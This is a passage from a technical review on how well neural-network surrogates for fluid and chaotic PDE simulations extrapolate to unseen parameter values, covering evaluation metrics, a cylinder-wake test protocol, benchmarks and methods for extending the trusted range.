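- An energy spectrum shows how much energy the flow has at each length scale. It exposes forecasts that lose or invent fine structure, but a field can have the right spectrum with its structures in the wrong places.
- The Wasserstein-1 distance does not depend on the order of the states, so a forecast that visits the right states too slowly can still score well.
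- Lyapunov exponents show whether a forecast is chaotic, but say little about which states it visits.
- A bifurcation diagram plots the long-run values of one quantity against the parameter. It shows whether the surrogate changes regime and at what value, which no test at a single parameter value can do.

Wyder and colleagues use simpler long-run measures, comparing spectra for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation and histograms of each variable for the Lorenz system. A histogram difference stops growing once two distributions no longer overlap. In the logistic map at a growth rate of 3.3, a forecast stuck at 0.697 would score the same as one stuck at 0.1, because neither matches the true values of 0.479 and 0.824. The Wasserstein-1 distance separates the two forecasts, at 0.172 and 0.552 respectively.

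Two finite solver runs of a chaotic system from different starting states also have a distance above zero. Researchers should report this distance as the lowest score a surrogate can be expected to reach. The rollouts must also be long enough to catch a slow collapse, and the sweep for a critical parameter value must start on the safe side of it to catch surrogates that collapse too early.

The equation residual is the amount left over when the forecast is inserted into the equation, so computing it doesn't require the true solution. A large residual is a useful warning, but Jiang and colleagues show that a small one doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. If σ is the smallest factor by which a change in the solution changes the residual, a forecast with a residual of ε can be wrong by about ε/σ. With σ = 0.01, a forecast with a residual of 0.001 can be wrong by about 0.1. They expect σ to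 be small for flows at low viscosity, where users would often most like a quick check.

### Why the degradation factor can punish an accurate model

As a ratio of two errors, the degradation factor measures how much worse a surrogate gets under a shift, which is different from how good it is. Compare two surrogates:

| | Error inside the range | Error outside the range | Degradation factor | Added error |
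|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate A | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Surrogate B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |

B is more robust by the degradation factor, but A is the better choice both inside and outside the range. A's error outside the range is a quarter of B's error there and half of B's error inside the range.

The degradation factor can also get worse when the error outside the training range stays the same. When Shi trained a U-Net five times as long, its error at the training Reynolds number more than halved but its error at 10,000 didn't change, so the factor rose from 10 to 23.

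Shikhman's results for the Poisson equation show how much the two rankings can differ. The convolutional neural operator had the highest ordinary error of the three networks, but its average factors on all four kinds of shift were below 1.1. The Fourier neural operator had the lowest ordinary error, but a factor of 18 when the grid changed. Multiplying each factor by the ordinary error shows which network forecasts better under the shift. Shikhman takes the worst error over a set of shifted tests, so adding a more distant test can raise the factor but never lower it. Factors from studies with different tests are therefore not comparable.

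Park and colleagues warn about the same weakness in their amplification factor, which divides the full-rollout error by the short-window error. A network that is equally inaccurate over both has a factor near 1. Walrus, a large pretrained network, had the lowest full-rollout error in 16 of 24 comparisons, but its median amplification was 2.7, compared with 2.0 across all the networks.

The factor works better for comparing shifts on the same surrogate, as when Shikhman found that a longer rollout hurt Navier-Stokes forecasts more than a change in viscosity did. For comparing surrogates, it is better to report both errors, as Tan and colleagues do for several of their systems, and to add the error of a surrogate trained at the target value.

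### The protocol for a cylinder wake

Suppose we want to test a surrogate for the two-dimensional wake behind a cylinder, trained at Reynolds numbers from 200 to 900. We leave a gap from 340 to 530. Its centre, 425, is a factor of 1.25 from the training data on both sides, and 160 and 1,125 lie a factor of 1.25 beyond the two ends. These are the solver runs:

| Purpose | Reynolds numbers | Runs |
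|---|---|---|
| Training | 8 values from 200 to 340 and 8 from 530 to 900 | 16 × 5 = 80 |
| Ordinary test | 3 training values and 6 values between training values | 9 × 10 = 90 |
| Gap test | 380, 425, 475 | 3 × 10 = 30 |
| Edge test below | 180, 160, 130, 100, 60, 40 | 6 × 10 = 60 |
| Edge test above | 1,000, 1,125, 1,350, 1,800 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| Training at target values | 100, 425, 1,125 | 3 × 80 = 240 |

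At each test value, five runs start like the training runs, from uniform flow with small random disturbances, and five start with a strong vortex upstream of the cylinder. These runs and the ordinary test at the training values fill all four cells of the two-by-two design. One run at each value continues for 100 shedding cycles to provide long-run statistics. We also repeat some runs at 1,800 on a finer grid to check that the solver's own error is much smaller than the surrogate's.

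The protocol takes 540 runs, almost half of them for the surrogates trained at target values. A smaller version could keep only the target at 1,125, but it would not test the other direction. Each target surrogate gets 80 runs at a single Reynolds number, while the main surrogate gets five at each of its own, so the target surrogate's error is an optimistic estimate of what is attainable.

We choose the settings by training on the 12 middle values and forecasting at the two lowest and two highest. We then train the chosen design ten times on all 16 values, three times with shuffled Reynolds numbers as a control, and three times at each target value. None of the other baselines needs further accurate simulations if every Reynolds number shares the same five ordinary starting states. Interpolating between solutions will probably do badly after a few cycles, because wakes at different Reynolds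 numbers shed vortices at slightly different rates, so they drift out of step and their average blurs.

Comparing 425 with 160 and 1,125 shows whether the gap is easier than the edges at equal ratios, and comparing 160 with 1,125 shows the effect of direction. The hardest values are at the bottom of the sweep, where the wake stops shedding vortices. The bifurcation diagram plots the size of the sideways velocity fluctuations behind the cylinder, which in the true flow shrink to zero as the Reynolds number falls towards 47. A surrogate that keeps shedding vortices at 40 has missed the regime change, and one that stops shedding at 70 has put the change at too high a Reynolds number.

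This example has one parameter, so it has no corner test. If the cylinder's cross-section also varied from round to flat, we would hold out the flattest shapes at the highest Reynolds numbers and test on them separately.

### What current benchmarks supply

Few public benchmarks come with these splits, and the largest collections are mainly sources of data from which researchers can build them:

| Benchmark | Unseen parameter values | Rollouts |
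|---|---|---|
| PDEBench | few values per system, with more variety in starting states | yes |
| APEBench | users can simulate any value | yes, the main focus |
| The Well | wide range of values that users can hold out | yes |
| RealPDEBench, as Park and colleagues split it | both ends of the Reynolds number range, pooled | yes |
| SIMSHIFT | three distances along one parameter | no, steady states only |
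| PDEInvBench | held-out values, a gap, both edges and corners | not in its own tests |
| Common task framework | one value inside the range and one outside | short forecasts only |

Goel and colleagues point out that PDEBench generates only a few parameter values for each system. A researcher can leave one of them out, but can't plot a detailed curve of error against the parameter. APEBench, by contrast, covers 46 equation set-ups and includes a solver, so users can generate runs at any parameter value. But its lead developer, Köhler, studies surrogates without a parameter input, so users who want to test extrapolation have to add the input and the splits themselves.

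SIMSHIFT has the clearest scale of difficulty, and it makes model selection part of the test. Setinek and colleagues provide the parameters of the test problems but not their solutions, and compare ways of choosing a network under that restriction. SIMSHIFT's four problems don't evolve in time, so error can't build up over a rollout, and a good result doesn't show that a surrogate can forecast step by step.

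The common task framework of Wyder and colleagues is the strictest about access to test data. Participants submit forecasts and a referee scores them on hidden data, so participants cannot pick the best of many runs on the test set. But its two parameter tests are small. They provide training data at three parameter values without disclosing the values, so a surrogate has to infer the parameter from a short stretch of the new run. Each test is a single short forecast to which the framework's long-run measures do not apply, so a surrogate could pass both and still settle into the wrong regime.

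PDEInvBench comes closest to the parameter splits described here. Its stirred flows cover 120 viscosities with 108 starting states each, enough for a detailed sweep with a gap and two edges. Completing the two-by-two design would still require new runs, because all the starting states come from the same kind of random field.

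## What extends the range over which a surrogate can be trusted?

Training data alone do not determine a forecast at a new parameter value, so the surrogate needs another constraint, such as the known equation, a symmetry, a combination of rules learned separately, or a few measurements of the new system. Researchers have tested most of these constraints only a short distance outside the training range.

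### Building in the known equation

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-integrated neural differentiable modeling for immersed boundary systems*, built a surrogate for flow past a cylinder that rotates back and forth. Each forecasting step has four stages:

1. A conventional scheme on a coarse grid moves the fluid and applies viscosity, in 20 small substeps.
2. A network corrects the errors of the coarse grid.
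3. The immersed boundary method, which represents a solid as marker points on a fixed grid, pushes the nearby fluid until it moves with the cylinder's surface.
4. A second network adjusts the velocity so that the fluid does not compress or expand. Conventional solvers do this by computing the pressure, usually their most expensive task.

The parameter is the cylinder's peak rotation rate, which sets the surface velocity in the third stage, so the networks don't have to learn how faster rotation changes the motion at the surface. The networks were trained at rates of 2 and 4 radians per second and tested at 3 and 5, each 1 radian per second from the nearest training value. Rollouts lasted 400 steps, twice as long as the training runs.

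Every model had a lower average error at a rotation rate of 3 than at 5, and the surrogate with built-in physics had the lowest error at both. At 5 its error grew slowly, while a purely learned network of similar size diverged, as did a copy trained with a penalty for violating the equations. But the purely learned network also diverged on a stationary cylinder under its training conditions, so its failure at 5 is weak evidence about the effect of rotation rate. The highest rotation rate tested was 25% above the highest in training. The Reynolds number was always 100, so the result does not cover changes in viscosity.

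A surrogate can also take the equation residual as an input, as the self-correcting network of Jiang and colleagues does at every grid point for each correction. When they replaced the residual with zeros, the corrections stopped improving the forecast, so the gain comes from the residual, not the extra computation.

The models were trained on flows at a viscosity of 0.0001 and tested at 0.00001. One of them is PINO, from *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* (2021), which can adjust its weights for each new problem by gradient descent on the residual. The table gives relative L2 errors over 20 frames.

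| Method | Training viscosity | One tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier neural operator | 0.035 | 0.136 |
| Poseidon | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| PINO, adjusted for each problem | 0.012 | 0.054 |
| Residual as input | 0.002 | 0.031 |

The network with the residual input was the most accurate at both the training viscosity and the new one, although its error rose 14-fold between them and the Fourier neural operator's rose only 4-fold. At the training viscosity, it took 0.19 seconds per forecast, compared with 23.3 seconds for the numerical solver and 44 seconds for PINO. It needed more corrections and more time at the new viscosity. The method requires the exact equation, including the new viscosity.

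### Learning the equation from a list of terms

If the equation is unknown, a surrogate can search for it among a list of candidate terms. *Symbolic Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a network whose inputs are the state, its spatial derivatives and the parameter. Each layer multiplies pairs of weighted sums, so the network can represent products such as p times x exactly. A penalty pushes unneeded weights to zero, much like the sparsity penalty that helped neural ODEs extrapolate into Lorenz chaos. A second, ordinary network then learns whatever the first one does not capture.

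The simplest test used the equation ds/dt = −s² + u(t), where the forcing u varies during the run. The scale of the forcing ranged up to 10 in training and was 14 in the extrapolation test. The symbolic network's advantage over a DeepONet was larger at 14 than within the training range.

The next table shows mean squared errors on three harder equations, again with larger forcing scales than in training. "Best other" is the lowest error among four existing methods. Each method was trained on 1,000 runs.

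| Equation | Symbolic, clean data | Best other, clean data | Symbolic, 3% noise | Best other, 3% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion and reaction | 0.000003 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.18 |
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky | 0.00002 | 1.31 | 0.41 | 1.94 |
| Navier-Stokes | 0.0006 | 2.26 | 1.37 | 2.85 |

With clean data, the symbolic network's error was thousands of times lower, but with 3% noise in the training data it was only two to five times lower. The method therefore extrapolates very well when it identifies the equation almost exactly, which is much harder with noisy data.

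A missed term can also be hard to notice. The true equation for diffusion and reaction was

∂s/∂t = 0.01 ∂²s/∂x² + 0.01 s² + u

After two of its three training stages, the network had learned

∂s/∂t = 0.0098 ∂²s/∂x² + u − 0.0083 s + 0.0046

It had replaced the small s² term with a straight line, which fits well because the term has little effect in the training runs. If a stronger forcing drove the state to 5, the true term would add 0.25 to the rate of change, while the line would subtract 0.037. The second network can correct this error only for states that occur in training.

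### Combining operators at test time

Serrano, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Generalization for Physics through Neural Operator Splitting*, extrapolate by adding up rules that a surrogate has already learned. They start from DISCO, in which a transformer reads part of a run and generates the weights of a small network, called an operator, that computes the state's rate of change. After training, they build a dictionary with one operator from each training run.

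One of their systems carries a wave at speed c and smooths it with a diffusion coefficient D:

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² − c ∂u/∂x

The training runs had either movement or diffusion, never both, with speed c and diffusion coefficient D at most 1. To forecast at speed 2.5, one can use operator splitting, applying the operators for speeds 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 in turn over the same time step. The three distances add up to exactly the distance the wave should move. For most combinations of terms, the result depends on the order of the operators, and the error per step is proportional to the square of the time step. A symmetric version applies the first operator for half a step at the start and half a step at the end, which makes the error per step proportional to the cube of the time step.

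The user does not supply c or D. The method receives 16 consecutive states of the new system and searches for the operators that best reproduce them:

1. It tests each of 256 operators alone and keeps the best four.
2. It adds each remaining operator to each of these four, and keeps the best four pairs.
3. It continues with triples and larger sets, and stops at five operators or when another one lowers the error by less than 5%.

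Each round after the first needs about 15,000 one-step forecasts (4 × 256 × 15). The search took about 26 seconds per test run on one graphics processor. The table gives the average relative error of rollouts, which are 34 steps long for the first two tests and 50 for the others. Every training coefficient was at most 1.

| Coefficient and test range | Fourier neural operator | DISCO without search | DISCO with search |
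|---|---|---|---|
| Wave speed, 1 to 3 | 0.492 | 0.768 | 0.052 |
| Diffusion, 1 to 3 | 0.166 | 0.159 | 0.002 |
| Nonlinear steepening, 1 to 2 | 0.166 | 0.088 | 0.016 |
| Dispersion, 1 to 2 | 0.317 | 1.007 | 0.022 |

Serrano and colleagues describe the gains as 10 to over 200 times, which is consistent with a comparison against MPP, a transformer with errors of 0.588 on speed and 0.409 on diffusion. Compared with DISCO without the search, the error fell by a factor of about 5 to 80.

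The search also handled combinations of terms that appeared only separately in training. Using operators for frictionless flow and pure diffusion, it forecast Navier-Stokes flow with an error of 0.066, compared with 0.572 without the search. It had the lowest error on six of seven such combinations.

The tests cover coefficients up to three times the training maximum, but none below the training minimum. The method only adds operators, so it cannot reach a nonzero coefficient below the smallest in its dictionary. For Navier-Stokes flow, the dictionary contains viscosities from 0.0001 to 0.01, so the method cannot model a flow with a viscosity of 0.00005. Extrapolation to higher Reynolds numbers usually requires viscosities below the dictionary's minimum.

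The dictionary must also contain the right kinds of terms. Adding a nonlinear term that no operator represented raised the error over 84 steps from 0.055 to 0.184 at a strength of 0.25. At a strength of 1, the error was 0.797, about the same as the error without the search.

### Using a change of scale

Scale-consistent training, like the climate-invariant inputs of climate emulators, uses a known regularity in the physics. An enlarged window of a flow behaves like a flow at a lower Reynolds number, so Li and colleagues add a training objective that compares the solution inside such a window with the network's solution of the rescaled problem. A network trained this way at a Reynolds number of 1,000 worked at values from 250 to 10,000, and the method lowered the error by 34% on average across four equations.

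That average includes Darcy flow and the Helmholtz equation, which have no time dependence, so it does not measure accuracy at a Reynolds number of 10,000. Cropping a flow can only lower its Reynolds number, so a window a quarter of the width of a flow at 1,000 gives an example at 250, but no window of that flow gives one at 10,000.

Shi found no benefit from a scale-consistency objective in the tenfold Reynolds number test. A Fourier neural operator had an error of 46.65% with the objective and 46.68% without it. Shi's network did not receive the viscosity, and it lacked the changes Li and colleagues made so that their network could represent many scales. Shi also does not describe how the objective was implemented. The result is therefore evidence against adding the objective to an ordinary network, but it does not refute the full method.

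### Training on rollouts

*Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (List, Chen and colleagues, 2024) separated two reasons why training on rollouts might help. First, the network trains on the imperfect states it will meet in use. Second, training can trace a late error back through earlier steps to its original cause and adjust the weights to correct it.

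One study compared one-step training with two kinds of rollout training, one that backpropagated gradients between steps and one that didn't. In most of these tests the network corrected a coarse solver. Rollouts without gradients between steps lowered the average error by 33% relative to one-step training, and adding the gradients lowered it by a further 15 percentage points.

Training rollouts cannot be arbitrarily long, because chaos eventually makes the gradients backpropagated through them useless. For the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, small errors grow by a factor of e in about 12 steps. Training worked with rollouts of up to about 18 steps when gradients were backpropagated between steps, but only up to about six when they were not.

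The test sets contained parameter values both inside and outside the training range:

| System | Training range | Test values inside | Test values outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuramoto-Sivashinsky, domain size divided by 2π | 5.6 to 10.4 | 6.8, 9.2 | 4.8, 11.2 |
| Cylinder wake, Reynolds number | 97.5 to 3,125 | 2,868.5 to 2,990 | 3,235 to 4,577.5 |
| Stirred flow, Reynolds number | 300 to 900 | 600 | 1,000 |

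List and colleagues average the errors over both groups, so the 33% and 15% do not measure how much rollout training helps outside the range. The stirred-flow test is also only 11% above the highest training value. *Learning Physical Operators using Neural Operators* found that longer training rollouts worsened forecasts of unfamiliar flows, so rollout training does not reliably extend the range.

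Keeping the solver made a larger difference than the training method. With networks of the same size, correcting a coarse solver gave errors 13 times lower on average than forecasting without one, even though the correcting network was trained without tracing. As in the hybrid network of Zhu and colleagues, the solver always uses the true parameter value.

### Choosing which parameter values to simulate

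The most direct way to extend the range is to simulate more of it, and choosing the parameter values carefully reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the next state depends linearly on the parameter p, and a researcher can do four runs, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. If the runs are evenly spaced from p = 2 to p = 3, the error of a fitted line at p = 3.5 has standard deviation 1.4σ. Placing two runs at each end of that interval lowers this to 1.1σ. Placing two runs at 2 and two at 3.5 lowers it to 0.7σ, because 3.5 is now a training value.

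Runs only at the ends of the parameter range would not reveal any curvature between them. An adaptive method chooses runs as it goes. It trains several surrogates on a few initial runs, simulates the parameter value at which their forecasts disagree most, and retrains. It can place more runs near a bifurcation, where forecasts tend to disagree, and fewer where the behaviour barely changes. But if all the surrogates make the same mistake at some value, they will not disagree there and the method will not choose it. The gain comes from interpolation, as it did when random carbon dioxide levels improved a climate emulator.

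### Adapting with a little data

Few-shot adaptation uses a short recording of the new system to adjust a trained surrogate. In CoDA, which Kirchmeyer and colleagues introduced in 2022, the network's weights are

W = W_c + c₁W₁ + c₂W₂ + …

The matrices stay fixed after training, and gradient descent fits only the few numbers c₁, c₂ and so on to the new recording. These numbers form the context vector, which plays the same role as the learned l of Trede and colleagues. *GEPS* uses a similar low-rank adjustment. With so few numbers to fit, a short recording can be enough, but the fitted adjustment can only be a combination of those learned in training.

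Serrano and colleagues gave GEPS the same 16 states as their search and measured rollout errors after different amounts of fitting:

| Fitting steps | Speed and diffusion combined, both inside the range | Speed above the range | Diffusion above the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.265 | 1.129 | 0.599 |
| 500 | 0.103 | 0.847 | 0.268 |
| 2,000 | 0.034 | diverged | diverged |

More fitting steadily improved the forecast when each coefficient was inside its training range. Outside the range, more fitting helped at first but then made the rollouts diverge. A closer match to 16 recorded states does not guarantee that the adapted network will be stable over the next 34.

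Such a test is no longer zero-shot, because the surrogate has trained on data from the new parameter value. Serrano and colleagues call their search zero-shot because it leaves the weights unchanged, but it still fits the forecaster to 16 states of the new system. Neither method should be ranked against a surrogate that receives only p and one starting state. If the recording comes from a sensor, adaptation makes good use of it. If it comes from a solver, the user has already run part of the simulation that the surrogate was supposed to replace, and the fitting time also counts towards the break-even number.

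PINO adapts without solved examples because its gradient descent uses the equation. *Physics-Informed Neural Operator for Learning Partial Differential Equations* starts this fitting from networks trained at different Reynolds numbers. For flows at 500, the error was 0.049 when fitting started from random weights, 0.038 from a network trained at 100, and 0.044 from one trained at 500. For flows at 400, a network trained at 300 gave no improvement over random weights. A network trained at a closer Reynolds number was therefore not reliably a better starting point. Going from 100 to 500 also required a separate fit for each flow, so the result is not evidence that the original network extrapolates that far.

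### Pretraining on many equations

Pretraining on many systems could help by placing more parameter values, and more kinds of behaviour, inside the training range. A small experiment by Serrano and colleagues supports the idea that variety helps. They trained DISCO on waves with both movement and diffusion, then tested it with coefficients up to 2. Without any search, its error was 0.278, compared with 0.097 when half of the training runs had only movement or only diffusion.

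Large pretrained networks have been less convincing at new coefficients. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, Poseidon was much more accurate than a Fourier neural operator at the training viscosity and still had about half its error at a tenth of that viscosity. But Poseidon's error rose 16-fold, compared with about tenfold on the undriven flow of Tan and colleagues. When the stirring force changed, the two networks had almost the same error, 0.566 and 0.557.

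The networks in these comparisons differ in design and size as well as in pretraining, so the comparisons do not isolate the effect of pretraining. A controlled test would pretrain one of two copies of the same network on the broad collection of equations, then train both copies on the same data from the target equation. MPP is designed for pretraining on many systems, but Serrano and colleagues trained it only on their own small datasets, so its poor extrapolation there is not evidence against pretraining.

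Pretraining also makes it harder to say what counts as extrapolation, because a viscosity outside the fine-tuning range may lie inside the pretraining range. To credit a pretrained network with extrapolation, researchers need to report how far the test parameters are from both ranges.

### Recognising a forecast outside the trusted range

The first check is whether the parameter value, in dimensionless form, lies inside the training range. This needs no forecast, but it can't show how far outside that range a surrogate remains accurate. The reliable-range formula of Trede and colleagues gives that distance, but accounts only for the error that a finite time step causes.

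A forecast with a smaller equation residual can have a larger error. On a turbulent flow at the training parameters, Jiang and colleagues found that adjusting PINO for each problem lowered its residual from 3.49 to 0.05 but raised its error from 0.08 to 0.21.

A user who has a short recording of the new system can first test the surrogate by having it forecast the later states in that recording. In the operator search, lower error on the recorded states was associated with lower rollout error. A poor fit even after the search would suggest that the dictionary lacks a necessary term. But the GEPS results show that a surrogate can fit a short recording well and still produce a forecast that diverges.

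An ensemble can estimate a surrogate's error without the equation or a recording. The user trains several networks from different starting weights and takes the spread of their forecasts as the estimate. Mouli and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, found that several other uncertainty estimates for neural operators fail on inputs only moderately outside the training domain, even when the network is accurate inside it. The spread of an ensemble tracked the error better.

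Ensembles can still be overconfident, because their spread measures only the errors that differ between networks. In the earlier example, a straight line through values at p = 2 and p = 3 misses a p² term, here 0.1p². Suppose each network fits such a line, with an independent error of standard deviation 0.01 at each value.

| p | Spread of the ensemble | Error that all the networks share | Shared error divided by spread |
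|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.007 | 0.025 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.2 | 9 |

The spread triples between 2.5 and 4, which correctly indicates that the forecast at 4 is less certain, but the shared error grows eightfold. A spread widened by a factor of 3.5 to match the error inside the range would cover only about 40% of the error at 4.

The Ikeda map is an extreme case. An ensemble of the 50 transformers would have wrongly agreed that no collapse was coming, but the estimates from the 24 reservoir computers were spread around the true critical value. Agreement is stronger evidence when the ensemble includes different kinds of network, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

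A solver run at the farthest parameter value the user needs can expose a shared mistake. For a surrogate trained on 1,000 simulations, one more run of similar size adds 0.1% to the compute used to generate data. If the forecast there is poor, further runs closer to the training range can locate where the surrogate starts to fail. If the forecast is good, the user still needs runs at intermediate parameter values wherever a bifurcation is possible.
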